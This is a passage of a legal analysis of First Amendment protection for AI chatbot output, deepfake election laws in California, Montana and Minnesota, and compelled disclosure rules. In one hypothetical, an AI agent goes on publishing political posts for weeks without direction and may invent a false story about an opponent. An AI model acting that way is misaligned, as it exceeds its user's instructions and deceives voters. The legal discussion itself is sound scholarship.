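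Other courts have dealt with chatbot output without settling whether it counts as speech. Two days before the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia judge ended a radio host's defamation suit over a ChatGPT answer that falsely described him as an embezzler. She ruled against him partly because he could not show "actual malice", a First Amendment safeguard for people who publish statements about public figures. Dobson Santiago observes that she applied ordinary defamation law as if the output were a publisher's speech, though she never had to decide whether it was. In July 2026 Google failed to end a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

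More rulings are likely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that in October 2026 a woman widowed by the 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14. None of these cases concerns elections, but if any court decides whether chatbot output is speech, lawyers would soon cite that holding in briefs about political bots.

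### Campaigns and citizens who speak through a tool

A campaign has a simpler argument for protection than either the developer or the voter. It can argue that it speaks through its chatbot as a corporation speaks through its staff. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare the model to money, reasoning that if people may pay to amplify their views, they may also use a model to do so. They doubt that a court would deny protection merely because the model's wording is unpredictable.

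A person can be connected to a model's words by prompting it for a particular message, choosing one draft out of twenty, or adopting a finished text, which means knowingly putting it forward as her own. Adoption is the strongest connection because it does not depend on who wrote the words, and even Salib accepts it. A ban on AI-drafted campaign leaflets would therefore restrict protected speech on almost any theory.

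The texting bots that campaigns used in 2026 are a slightly less clear case of a campaign's own speech, since nobody reads a reply before the voter does. But the campaign picks the voters, the candidate's voice and the case to make. It makes much the same choices when it sends out a volunteer with talking points, and it doesn't hear what she says on the doorstep either. Unlike the bot, the volunteer is a person who chooses her words and has her own rights, so the analogy better supports the campaign's claim that the message is its own speech than the same claim about each sentence.

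### An agent that has run for weeks

Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, describes a hard case. A campaign volunteer gives an AI agent a single instruction, to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and publishing its own posts. The volunteer had a political purpose, but she did not write, select or adopt any particular post. A law that requires a label on machine-made election advocacy, but not on the same words from a person, would burden her speech if her instruction counts as adoption. Otherwise, the state's position is much stronger.

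A hacking case, Amazon v. Perplexity, offers the volunteer some help. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that when a customer sent Perplexity's AI agent to Amazon's site, the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). The volunteer could argue that if an agent's acts belong to its user, its posts do too.

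The argument only partly supports her position. The court was interpreting a computer-fraud statute at the preliminary-injunction stage, and it stressed that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of its user's directions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces the passage. The volunteer's agent, however, has had no directions for weeks. A person can also be responsible for an act without expressing anything by it, just as an employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's crash.

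Crawford would borrow an answer from copyright law. The US Copyright Office considers how much a person contributed creatively and how predictably the output followed from that person's choices. The office traces the contribution test to an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Court held that the photographer was the author, even though a camera made the image, because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and draperies. A digital paintbrush is predictable because it follows the artist's hand, while an image generator produces things its user could not have foreseen.

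Applied to speech, the test gives these results:

- A journalist who drafts an article and has AI tighten the prose is the speaker.
- An artist who tries hundreds of prompts and arranges the results is the speaker of the selection and arrangement only.
- A campaign operative whose agents write, post and refine thousands of messages from one broad objective is not the speaker.
- A website that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with token human review presumably is not, unless it can show real editorial choices.

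Anyone with ordinary evidence of her own work, such as drafts or chat logs, would be presumed to be speaking. The presumption would reverse for output produced too fast or in too great a volume for a person to oversee.

The operative's claim is the weak point. Crawford measures predictability by the words, which are what matter in copyright. In an election the message may matter more, and "vote for Rivera" was perfectly predictable from an instruction to promote Rivera. A court could reasonably treat the posts' support for Rivera as the operative's speech, but not a false story the agent made up about the opponent. Branum's volunteer would have a still better claim if she had read the feed each week and left the agent running, because agency law lets people ratify acts they learn of and accept.

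### The cost of proving that a person wrote it

Branum's main objection is that Crawford's test might work in a single lawsuit, where a court can demand logs and testimony, but not across a whole platform. A platform would have to sort millions of posts, often from the text alone, and no existing tool can do that. OpenAI withdrew its own AI-text detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and detectors disproportionately flag people writing in a second language. A file's recorded history may show that AI software was used on it. A personhood credential certifies that an account holder is human, but a verified person can still post text that a model produced.

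She expects institutions to ask only whether a person is present, because they can answer that question. Speakers would then have to identify themselves to someone before posting, and would lose some of the anonymity that the Supreme Court protected for leafleters in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). Crawford's presumption only partly solves this problem. Someone who anonymously criticizes a mayor forty times a day may have to hand over chat logs to keep the presumption. Collecting such proof is risky, as age checks have shown. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed about 70,000 images of government IDs.

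Branum's doctrinal argument relies on Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025). Texas required adults to prove their age before visiting certain sexually explicit websites. The Supreme Court reasoned that Texas could keep minors out because they have no right to material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults was incidental. It therefore applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny and upheld the law. If machine output that nobody has adopted is not speech, a state that let only verified humans post on large platforms could make the same argument: it is keeping out unprotected material, and any burden on human posters is incidental. Every citizen would have to prove she was human before discussing an election there, and the law would face only intermediate scrutiny.

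Branum presents this as an argument a government could make, and Paxton gives courts good reasons to reject it. That case involved a narrow class of sexual material and a long-accepted power to shield children from it. The majority could also point to the familiar practice of asking for proof of age, but no American tradition requires people to prove they are human before political speech. The risk is greatest if courts first accept the no-speech theory in full. Branum herself acknowledges that no one needs to establish whether an unknown speaker is human under a law aimed at a known chatbot provider, or one requiring automated replies to be labeled as automated. Drafters can avoid most of her objection by regulating such known systems and leaving unidentified accounts alone.

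### Foreign deployers

A foreign government that runs the same agent has much less protection. The Supreme Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. For foreigners living in the United States, the main case is Bluman v. FEC (2011). Two foreign citizens working in New York on temporary visas wanted to give money to candidates, and one also wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. Federal law forbade both. A three-judge federal court, in an opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law, because the country has a compelling interest in limiting foreign citizens' participation in its democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2012 without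 an opinion, so only the result is binding, not the reasoning.

In Bluman, the court read the statute to cover contributions, as well as spending that expressly urges a vote for or against a candidate. It did not decide whether Congress could also stop foreign citizens from arguing about issues. Many influence campaigns argue only about issues. The Chinese bots that posted against AI data centers may never have named a candidate, in which case Bluman would give little support to a law against them.

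Lamont also remains good law, so Americans may read foreign propaganda. The plaintiffs in Bluman were would-be speakers, so the court did not rule on a reader's claim. A state is safest if it prohibits the foreign operator's spending and leaves readers free to seek out the material. Lyons draws another caution from TikTok v. Garland (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against Chinese control of the app. The Court relied on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data and declined to endorse the government's worry about covert manipulation of content.

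A ban on foreign use should also depend on who deploys the system. If an American campaign runs a Chinese model on its own computers, the deployer is American, so Bluman does not apply.

### How the theory changes the test

The standard of review is least certain for labels and reports, because Lyons expects intermediate scrutiny for disclosure mandates in general, while the Supreme Court's election cases point to exacting scrutiny. Depending on which theory it accepted, a court would probably review the four measures as follows.

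| Measure | The developer speaks | The voter has a right to receive | The campaign or citizen speaks through the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI systems urging a vote | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny, once a court accepts that the output is speech | Strict scrutiny, with the strongest claim of the three |
| Label on AI political messages | Exacting scrutiny if the label counts as election disclosure; otherwise strict or intermediate | Probably the lightest review, since the voter still gets the message and learns more | Exacting scrutiny if it works like a notice of who paid; strict if it forces the speaker to disparage the message |
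| Report to a regulator | Exacting or intermediate scrutiny for facts; closer to strict for opinions | Little or none, unless the report names voters who asked questions, which raises the problem in Lamont | Exacting scrutiny, as for campaign-finance reports |
| Ban on foreign use | Little or none if the rule binds only the foreign user; strict if it limits what an American developer may say | Unsettled: Lamont favours the reader, while Mandel shows that she can lose | No protection for an operator abroad; for a foreign citizen in the country, strict scrutiny that a ban on express advocacy can survive |

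## Why bans on deceptive AI election content have mostly failed

Once a court finds a protected speaker or listener, a ban on AI political messages normally faces strict scrutiny. Several legislatures have tried to avoid that by banning only deceptive content, on the theory that a fabricated recording of a candidate deserves no protection. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court had already rejected the broader theory that false statements are unprotected simply because they are false.

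### Lies and the First Amendment

Xavier Alvarez, a California water district board member, falsely told a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the federal Stolen Valor Act. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), six justices voted to strike the act down. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, held that falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment. The lies that government may punish, such as fraud, defamation and perjury, usually do some further harm. He also thought the government could expose impostors by publishing a list of real recipients.

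Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan supplied the other two votes and would have applied intermediate scrutiny to lies about easily checked facts. Because Kennedy wrote for only four justices, a state defending a deepfake law can argue that Breyer's easier test controls. But Breyer also warned that punishing false statements in politics carries a high risk of censorship. Even Justice Samuel Alito, who would have upheld the act, thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on some matters of public concern.

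Two federal appeals courts soon applied Alvarez to campaign lies. Minnesota had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread a false claim about a ballot question in campaign material. Groups opposed to school-funding measures sued, and in 281 Care Committee v. Arneson (2014) the Eighth Circuit struck the statute down. The judges faulted Minnesota for offering "common sense" instead of evidence that false claims change elections. They were also troubled that opponents could file complaints "at a tactically calculated time", a passage that Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, quote against Montana's deepfake law. A campaign that has to answer a complaint in its last weeks loses time and money even if the complaint fails.

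Ohio's dispute in Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus ended in the same way. An anti-abortion group had planned a billboard accusing Representative Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion when he voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission, which policed false campaign statements. The Supreme Court first used the case to settle when a speaker may sue, and the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's law in 2016. The court found that the commission did not screen out frivolous complaints and might not rule until after the vote. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and applied to companies that only carried an advertiser's message.

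The Ohio commission would have had to decide whether the health-care vote amounted to a vote for abortion funding, which was a matter of political argument. Deepfake laws look safer in this respect because an official needs to decide only whether the candidate said the words in the recording. But legislators have usually added other conditions, which have caused much of the trouble.

| | California, AB 2839 | Montana, SB 25 | Minnesota, section 609.771 |
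|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Distributing, knowingly and with malice, realistic altered media that is reasonably likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome, from 120 days before the vote | Paying for or sponsoring an ad that the sponsor knew or should have known was a deepfake of a candidate or party, within 60 days of the start of voting | Spreading a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result, in set periods before conventions and elections |
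| Exemptions | Satire, and candidates depicting themselves, but only with a label; lighter rules for broadcasters and websites | Satire, with no label; any ad that carries the state's notice; news, broadcasters and platforms on certain conditions | None for satire |
| Remedy | Suits by officials or by anyone who received the content | Suits by candidates and parties; civil penalties; up to two years in prison for a third violation | Prosecution, with up to five years in prison for a repeat offence; court orders at the request of officials, candidates or the person depicted |
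| Result | Final judgment for the plaintiffs, August 29, 2025; appealed | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs only, September 16, 2026 | No injunction and no ruling on the merits |

### California's AB 2839

California's legislature acted largely in response to one video. On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, published "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", in which an imitation of the vice president's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post got more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. He signed AB 2839 on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day.

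Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of the law in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). California had argued that the law punished only knowing falsehoods that do tangible harm, which *Alvarez* seemed to allow. Judge Mendez answered that *Alvarez* referred to harms already recognised in law, such as invasion of privacy, and that these did not include a general harm to "electoral integrity". The California law also required only a likelihood of harm, not actual harm. He observed that an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might break the law by undermining confidence in the result.

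Judge Mendez issued his final judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California) on August 29, 2025. By then the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert had joined the case. Both sides accepted that at least strict scrutiny applied. Mendez found that the law discriminated in three ways. It covered only certain topics, it gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than other speakers, and it discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that harmed a candidate but allowed ones that flattered her.

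The last finding, viewpoint discrimination, hurt the state's defense most. Moody v. NetChoice requires courts hearing facial challenges to weigh a law's invalid applications against its valid ones, so a state could defend its law by listing many vicious fakes that it may lawfully ban. Judge Mendez held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time an official applies it, so such a list could not save AB 2839. He added that the law would have failed the comparison anyway.

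California did persuade him that it had a compelling interest. Its legislators had cited the robocalls of January 2024 in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, and an expert explained how deepfakes can confuse voters and reduce their trust. The law failed because the state had not shown that it used the least restrictive means. Judge Mendez named several narrower choices:

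- limiting the ban to lies that actually interfere with, coerce or intimidate voters
- limiting it to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting
- letting only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue
- relying on fact-checking, public education and existing law on defamation and privacy

The judge also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might hurt her with some voters and help her with others, so nobody could know in advance whether it was likely to harm her "electoral prospects". At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not take a position on whether the Harris video broke the law.

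### Why the parody label failed

California's lawyers pointed out that satirists could keep publishing if they labelled their work as manipulated. The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen and, in a video, stay there throughout. On Kohls's video it would have filled the whole frame. In October 2024 Judge Mendez found this requirement too burdensome even under the gentler test for election disclosure. He wrote that a labelling rule might survive "if narrowly tailored enough", and he left in force a rule requiring audio recordings to carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

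Judge Mendez was stricter in 2025. California argued for exacting scrutiny, but he applied strict scrutiny because the notice compelled speech from people doing creative work. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size requirement, but the law would still have made satirists label their fakes while others had no such duty, even though fakes meant to fool people are more harmful. The audio rule, which applied only to candidates depicting themselves, failed for a similar reason.

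This part of the judgment therefore depended on facts specific to AB 2839, and a requirement to put a modest label on all realistic fakes would be a different case. It would still have to overcome the judge's view that labels of this kind face strict scrutiny, which is broader than it needed to be.

In July 2026, Monforton and Schulman, whose side had also represented Kohls, counted only two courts that had ruled on the First Amendment questions about political deepfake bans. Both were trial courts, one in California and one in Hawaii, so the Ninth Circuit had apparently not yet decided California's appeal (No. 25-6138). A companion law, AB 2655, which put duties on large platforms, was struck down separately under Section 230.

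Hawaii's law required only recklessness, while California's required knowledge and malice. In Babylon Bee v. Lopez (2026), the court rejected the Hawaii law and, like Judge Mendez, regarded targeted counterspeech as a workable alternative. It also suggested public education.

### Montana's SB 25

Montana's legislature passed *SB 25* in 2025, between Judge Mendez's first and final orders. The law avoids some of California's mistakes. It exempts satire without requiring a label, allows only candidates and parties to sue, and makes them prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. An advertiser can also avoid the ban by printing a notice that the image "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", which is closer to an admission of deception than to a neutral label. But the law is harsher than California's in other ways. It covers sponsors who should have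 known that an ad was a deepfake, even if they didn't, and it makes a third violation a felony.

In 2026, Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent voters mailers about legislators' records, illustrated with altered pictures. Two showed candidates wearing pronoun pins and holding pride flags, to criticise bills they had supported. Another criticised a vote for a higher gas tax by showing a candidate holding a pump that spilled banknotes, with the price given as an "Arm" and a "Leg". Nobody could mistake the pump picture for a real event. The flag pictures are harder to judge, because a reader might believe that a candidate had posed for one.

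Three candidates complained to Chris Gallus, the Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened investigations. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6. On August 20, the day before the hearing, Gallus told the court that the images "fall squarely" within the definition of satire and that he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a release from Bartel's lawyers. The satire exemption applied, but establishing that took about four months and a lawsuit, so it does little for a speaker whose targets can start an investigation simply by filing a form.

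On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that the promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case and that the law was both content-based and viewpoint-based. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the law too loosely tailored to it, according to the summary of the order in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Bartel's lawyers had also argued, drawing on FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate (2022), that government may restrict political speech only to prevent corruption. Neither Judge Watters nor Judge Mendez went that far, so states still have an accepted reason to legislate.

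Montana had a stronger defense against the charge of viewpoint discrimination than California did. SB 25 covers deepfakes made to injure a candidate's reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", and the second phrase could include flattering fakes. Bartel's lawyers argued that the law still allowed pictures of Donald Trump playing professional football but banned pictures of him in a fascist's uniform. The legislature had weakened the state's defense by writing in the preamble that it feared "false, negative portrayals". Drafters can avoid much of this dispute by leaving injury to reputation out of the definition and covering every realistic fabrication of a candidate's words or acts.

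The sponsor had also conceded in committee that she had not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana. The Eighth Circuit had criticised Minnesota for the same lack of evidence in 2014.

Judge Watters, citing Trump v. CASA, limited her order to Bartel and his committee, so Montana's law still applied to other advertisers in the November election. CASA also narrowed the relief in California, where Judge Mendez's October 2024 order had stopped the state from enforcing AB 2839 against anyone. His final judgment, two months after CASA, protected only the named plaintiffs. The Montana order binds officials, as Lutey (2026) describes it in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, so it may not stop a candidate from suing Bartel in state court under the statute's separate right to sue. A speaker who wants certainty has to bring her own case or join one, and trade association suits or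 class actions may become the usual way to do so.

### Minnesota's section 609.771

Minnesota's law is still in force, but no court has upheld it on the merits. Kohls challenged it in 2024 together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his Harris video. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused a preliminary injunction for reasons that had little to do with free speech. She found that Kohls lacked standing (a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue) because he labeled his videos as parody, so a reasonable viewer would not take them for real and the statute did not cover them. Franson had waited more than a year after the law passed to sue, which undercut her claim that she needed urgent relief. The Eighth Circuit has also refused to block the law.

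X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued separately in April 2025 and lost on standing. That ruling barred X Corp. from bringing the challenge but did not decide whether the law is constitutional, so a different speaker can still raise the same arguments. The most likely challenger is someone who wants to publish a realistic, unlabelled fake before an upcoming election and sues promptly.

A court that reaches the merits of Minnesota's statute will find arguments on both sides. In its favor, the statute covers only fakes "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" them, which excludes Bartel's gas pump. It also covers fakes meant to influence the result in either direction, so it is harder to call viewpoint-based than California's. Against it, the statute has no exemption for satire and threatens prison, and a convicted candidate can lose the nomination or the office. Federal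 judges in Minnesota must also follow 281 Care Committee, in which the Eighth Circuit struck down the state's earlier attempt to punish campaign lies.

The state will need better evidence than it first offered. Judge Provinzino excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, because it cited nonexistent articles. Hancock had used an AI model to help prepare the declaration.

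### The states' best arguments

Judges prefer to remedy a lie with a true reply. States answer that a fake released on the eve of an election may mislead voters before anyone can reply. California's expert called political deepfakes "sticky" and said that they spread too quickly for governments to counter. Judge Mendez quoted a passage by Justice Louis Brandeis in Whitney v. California (1927) against the state, but it also supports the state's argument about timing. Brandeis preferred more speech to enforced silence "if there be time" to expose the falsehood.

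Judge Mendez relied on the plaintiffs' expert, who described Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users add corrections to posts, and Grok, X's chatbot, as solutions already in use. This evidence is weaker than the judgment suggests, because it shows that the tools exist but not how many voters see a correction before they vote. Under strict scrutiny, however, the state must prove that alternatives would fail, so even weak evidence from the plaintiffs can be enough.

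The statutes also fit poorly with the argument that candidates lack time to reply to deceptive content before the vote. California's ban began 120 days before the election, when candidates had months to reply, and for some content it continued for 60 days afterwards. A ban limited to the last few days would fit the argument much better, but it might achieve little. A judge would have to hear both sides and issue an order within those days, and a fine imposed after the election could not undo the content's effect on the vote.

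The states' other argument is that a fabricated recording is not an opinion. Voters discount what a candidate's enemies say about her, but they treat a recording as evidence. In the preamble to SB 25, Montana's legislators compared a deepfake to a video that someone is forced to make under threat. The comparison captures how a deepfake injures a candidate by making her appear to speak against herself, which an ordinary attack ad does not do.

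Courts have given two reasons for rejecting bans on deceptive AI election content. First, the First Amendment can protect false statements of fact, as it protected Alvarez from prosecution for falsely claiming to have received a medal. Second, altered images belong to a long tradition of political ridicule, so Judge Mendez described videos and posts online as "the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of today". A Montana legislator has also argued that an AI image differs little from a real photograph published with a false story.

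These replies work well for parody, and the successful plaintiffs have been satirists and a committee whose mailers the regulator himself called satire. No court has yet ruled for someone who made a realistic fake and intended voters to believe it, and the case for a ban would be strongest against that person. So far, legislators have written statutes that cover both that person and satirists such as Kohls and the Babylon Bee, and the satirists have sued first.

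### What governments can still punish

Defamation law already covers some deepfakes. A candidate must prove that the fake conveyed a false statement of fact that damaged her reputation, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk, a standard called actual malice. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the Supreme Court explained that an invented quotation can injure someone simply by making her appear to have said it, and the reasoning extends naturally to a cloned voice. The claim fails if no reasonable viewer would take the fake as fact, which protects obvious mockery. Even when a claim succeeds, damages usually come long after the election.

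Fraud requires a lie that someone relies on and that causes a real loss, as when a deepfake of a candidate asking for donations leads supporters to send money to a swindler. California argued that voters suffer a comparable injury when a deepfake persuades them to change their votes, but Judge Mendez rejected the argument because AB 2839 required neither reliance nor actual injury.

Governments may also punish impersonation. Kennedy's opinion in Alvarez mentioned laws against posing as a government officer or falsely claiming to speak for the government, which would cover a call in the cloned voice of a county election clerk. The law on impersonating candidates is less settled. Federal law bars candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for a rival in a damaging way, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission confirmed that this applies whatever technology they use. The ban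 does not cover people acting independently of a candidate.

A new statute would be easiest to defend if it covered only deception about the mechanics of voting. In Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places but did not doubt that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". Judge Mendez suggested the same limit for California. Election dates and polling places are matters of record, so officials can enforce such a rule without settling political disputes.

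Prosecutors can still lose such cases. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden robocalls, although the Federal Communications Commission had fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. That same year, the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of Douglass Mackey, who had posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. The judges found too little evidence that he had joined the conspiracy charged, and did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the posts. Mackey's prosecutors had to rely on an old civil-rights conspiracy statute. A state could instead make it an offence, even when acting alone, to knowingly give voters false information about when, where or how to vote with the intent to keep them from voting. The law would not need to mention AI, and it would cover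 both cloned voices and printed flyers.

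## Using the test for commercial disclosures

Legislators who cannot ban AI political content often require companies to disclose information about it instead. Such a rule is easiest to defend under Zauderer review, the most lenient of the four tests. Zauderer can support a required notice on a subscription chatbot, but rarely one on a campaign's post.

### A lawyer's advertisement in Ohio

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, placed a newspaper advertisement offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. It included a drawing of the device and told readers that "if there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." The advertisement brought him 106 clients, and Ohio filed a disciplinary complaint against him. Its objections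 included the drawing. It also objected to the promise about fees, because a client who lost could still owe the costs of the lawsuit.

UMKC's law-school text *Permissible Advertising Expands* describes how the Court struck down Ohio's ban on pictures in lawyers' advertisements but let the state require lawyers to mention possible costs. Few readers would know that lawyers distinguish "fees" from "costs", so a promise to charge no fees could easily mislead them. Because the Court protects advertising mainly for the information it gives consumers, it reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in leaving facts out. It also observed that Ohio had not tried to prescribe what people should believe about politics or religion, a remark that challengers to a label on political messages can quote.

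### What each element requires

For the test to apply, the required statement must be commercial speech. For ordinary advertising, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a product and has an economic motive. These questions do not work well for a report that a company writes only because a statute requires it, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, argues in a brief supporting California against xAI. The Ninth Circuit has therefore also treated compelled statements as commercial when they inform people about an actual or potential transaction. In 2025 it applied that rule to the drug-price reports that Oregon requires from manufacturers. According to a court summary that PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade group, filed with the Supreme Court, the judges did not decide which of the two commercial-speech tests applied.

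The statement must also be factual, and a literally true statement can fail if its wording conveys a moral judgement. In National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that made some companies say their products had not been found "DRC conflict free", a reference to minerals that financed war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The majority thought the phrase made companies accept moral responsibility for the war. Other courts are more lenient, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted cigarette warnings with graphic pictures of disease as factual.

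Courts gave the word "uncontroversial" little weight until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018. California had required two notices from pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to this notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

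The second notice failed even though it was true. It required unlicensed centres to state that they had no licence as a medical facility and no licensed provider. California had offered only a hypothetical harm, and the Court held that a state must show a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and go "no broader than reasonably necessary" to remedy it. The notice was also too large. It had to appear on site in at least 48-point type and on all advertising, where its type had to match or exceed the surrounding text, according to the Cato Institute's *NIFLA v. Becerra*. The justices gave the example of a "Choose Life" billboard that would have to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. California's legislature repeated the mistake in AB 2839, which required an oversized label on parody.

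NIFLA therefore tightened two elements at once. Courts disagree about what counts as a controversy. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, because the notice did not force sellers to take part in a heated political dispute. Later panels struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A required warning that AI chatbots change votes would invite the same challenge, since the size of that effect is open to scientific dispute.

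The notice must also be reasonably related to the government's interest and must not be unduly burdensome. The first requirement is usually easy to meet if the notice supplies a fact that buyers lack. The second is more often the problem. San Francisco lost in 2019 because its health warning had to fill 20% of any poster advertising sugary drinks, when the city's own evidence suggested that half that space would be enough.

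### Whether the state must be correcting a deception

Ohio's rule in Zauderer addressed a misleading promise, and some judges and many businesses would apply the test only to rules of that kind. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that xAI would limit the doctrine to rules that prevent consumer deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a transaction. Most courts have applied it more broadly. In American Meat Institute v. USDA (2014), the full D.C. Circuit applied Zauderer to labels showing where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, although the government did not claim to be preventing deception. The Ninth Circuit took the same view of Berkeley's phone notice.

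If Zauderer does not apply to a commercial disclosure, a court applies Central Hudson, which requires a closer fit between the rule and its aim. A noncommercial disclosure normally faces strict scrutiny unless it qualifies as an election disclosure. Some courts avoid the argument about deception by going straight to Central Hudson and upholding the rule if it passes, so a state that prepares its evidence for Central Hudson does not have to win that argument.

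The Supreme Court's 2025–26 term barely changed when this test applies. In Chiles v. Salazar, a licensed counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, as it applied to conversations with clients. The Court treated the ban as a viewpoint-based regulation of speech. It listed the rule on disclosing "factual, noncontroversial information" in commercial speech among its recognised exceptions and found that Colorado's law did not involve that rule. The Court's description of the rule does not mention deception, which helps states a little, but the Court had no reason to consider whether the rule covers only disclosures that prevent deception. After Chiles, a state cannot get lenient review of a law on what a chatbot tells people merely by comparing the service to a licensed profession, because the Court gives professionals' speech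 much the same protection as anyone else's.

### Reports that ask for an opinion

In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on their content rules. Each report had to include whether and how the company defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and what it did about such content. California argued that it was asking only for facts about a service that people use, and the trial judge agreed and applied Zauderer.

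The appeals court reversed. It regarded the categories as "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" and objected, in a passage quoted by AEI, that a company would have to recast its practices "in language prescribed by the State". A platform that had never used the word "disinformation" would have to state its position on disinformation. The panel applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed, but it suggested that a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California later settled with X Corp. and agreed not to enforce the requirement to report on the categories.

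The dispute was as much about who chose the vocabulary as about the facts. A state could lawfully require the same company to post its policy on impersonating candidates, if it has one, in the words it already uses. But a state that demanded the company's "policy on AI election manipulation" would be asking it to accept the state's view of what counts as manipulation.

A month before X Corp., another Ninth Circuit panel had blocked a reporting duty in the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. That case is also called NetChoice v. Bonta, but it is separate from the dispute over personalised feeds. The act required online businesses to report on each new feature that children were likely to use, assessing the risk that it would expose them to harmful content and planning how to reduce that risk. The court held that this was not commercial speech because a business had to form and state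 an opinion about which content harms children. It also thought that the duty made companies censor content on the state's behalf. Under strict scrutiny, California could not show that education or voluntary filters would be inadequate. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026) reported that the state asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to lift a later injunction against the act.

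These two rulings are the most serious obstacle to any law requiring an AI company to assess how its model might manipulate voters. The company would have to form an opinion about a political harm, and a plan to reduce that harm would mean changing what the model says.

### How one climate scheme split in three

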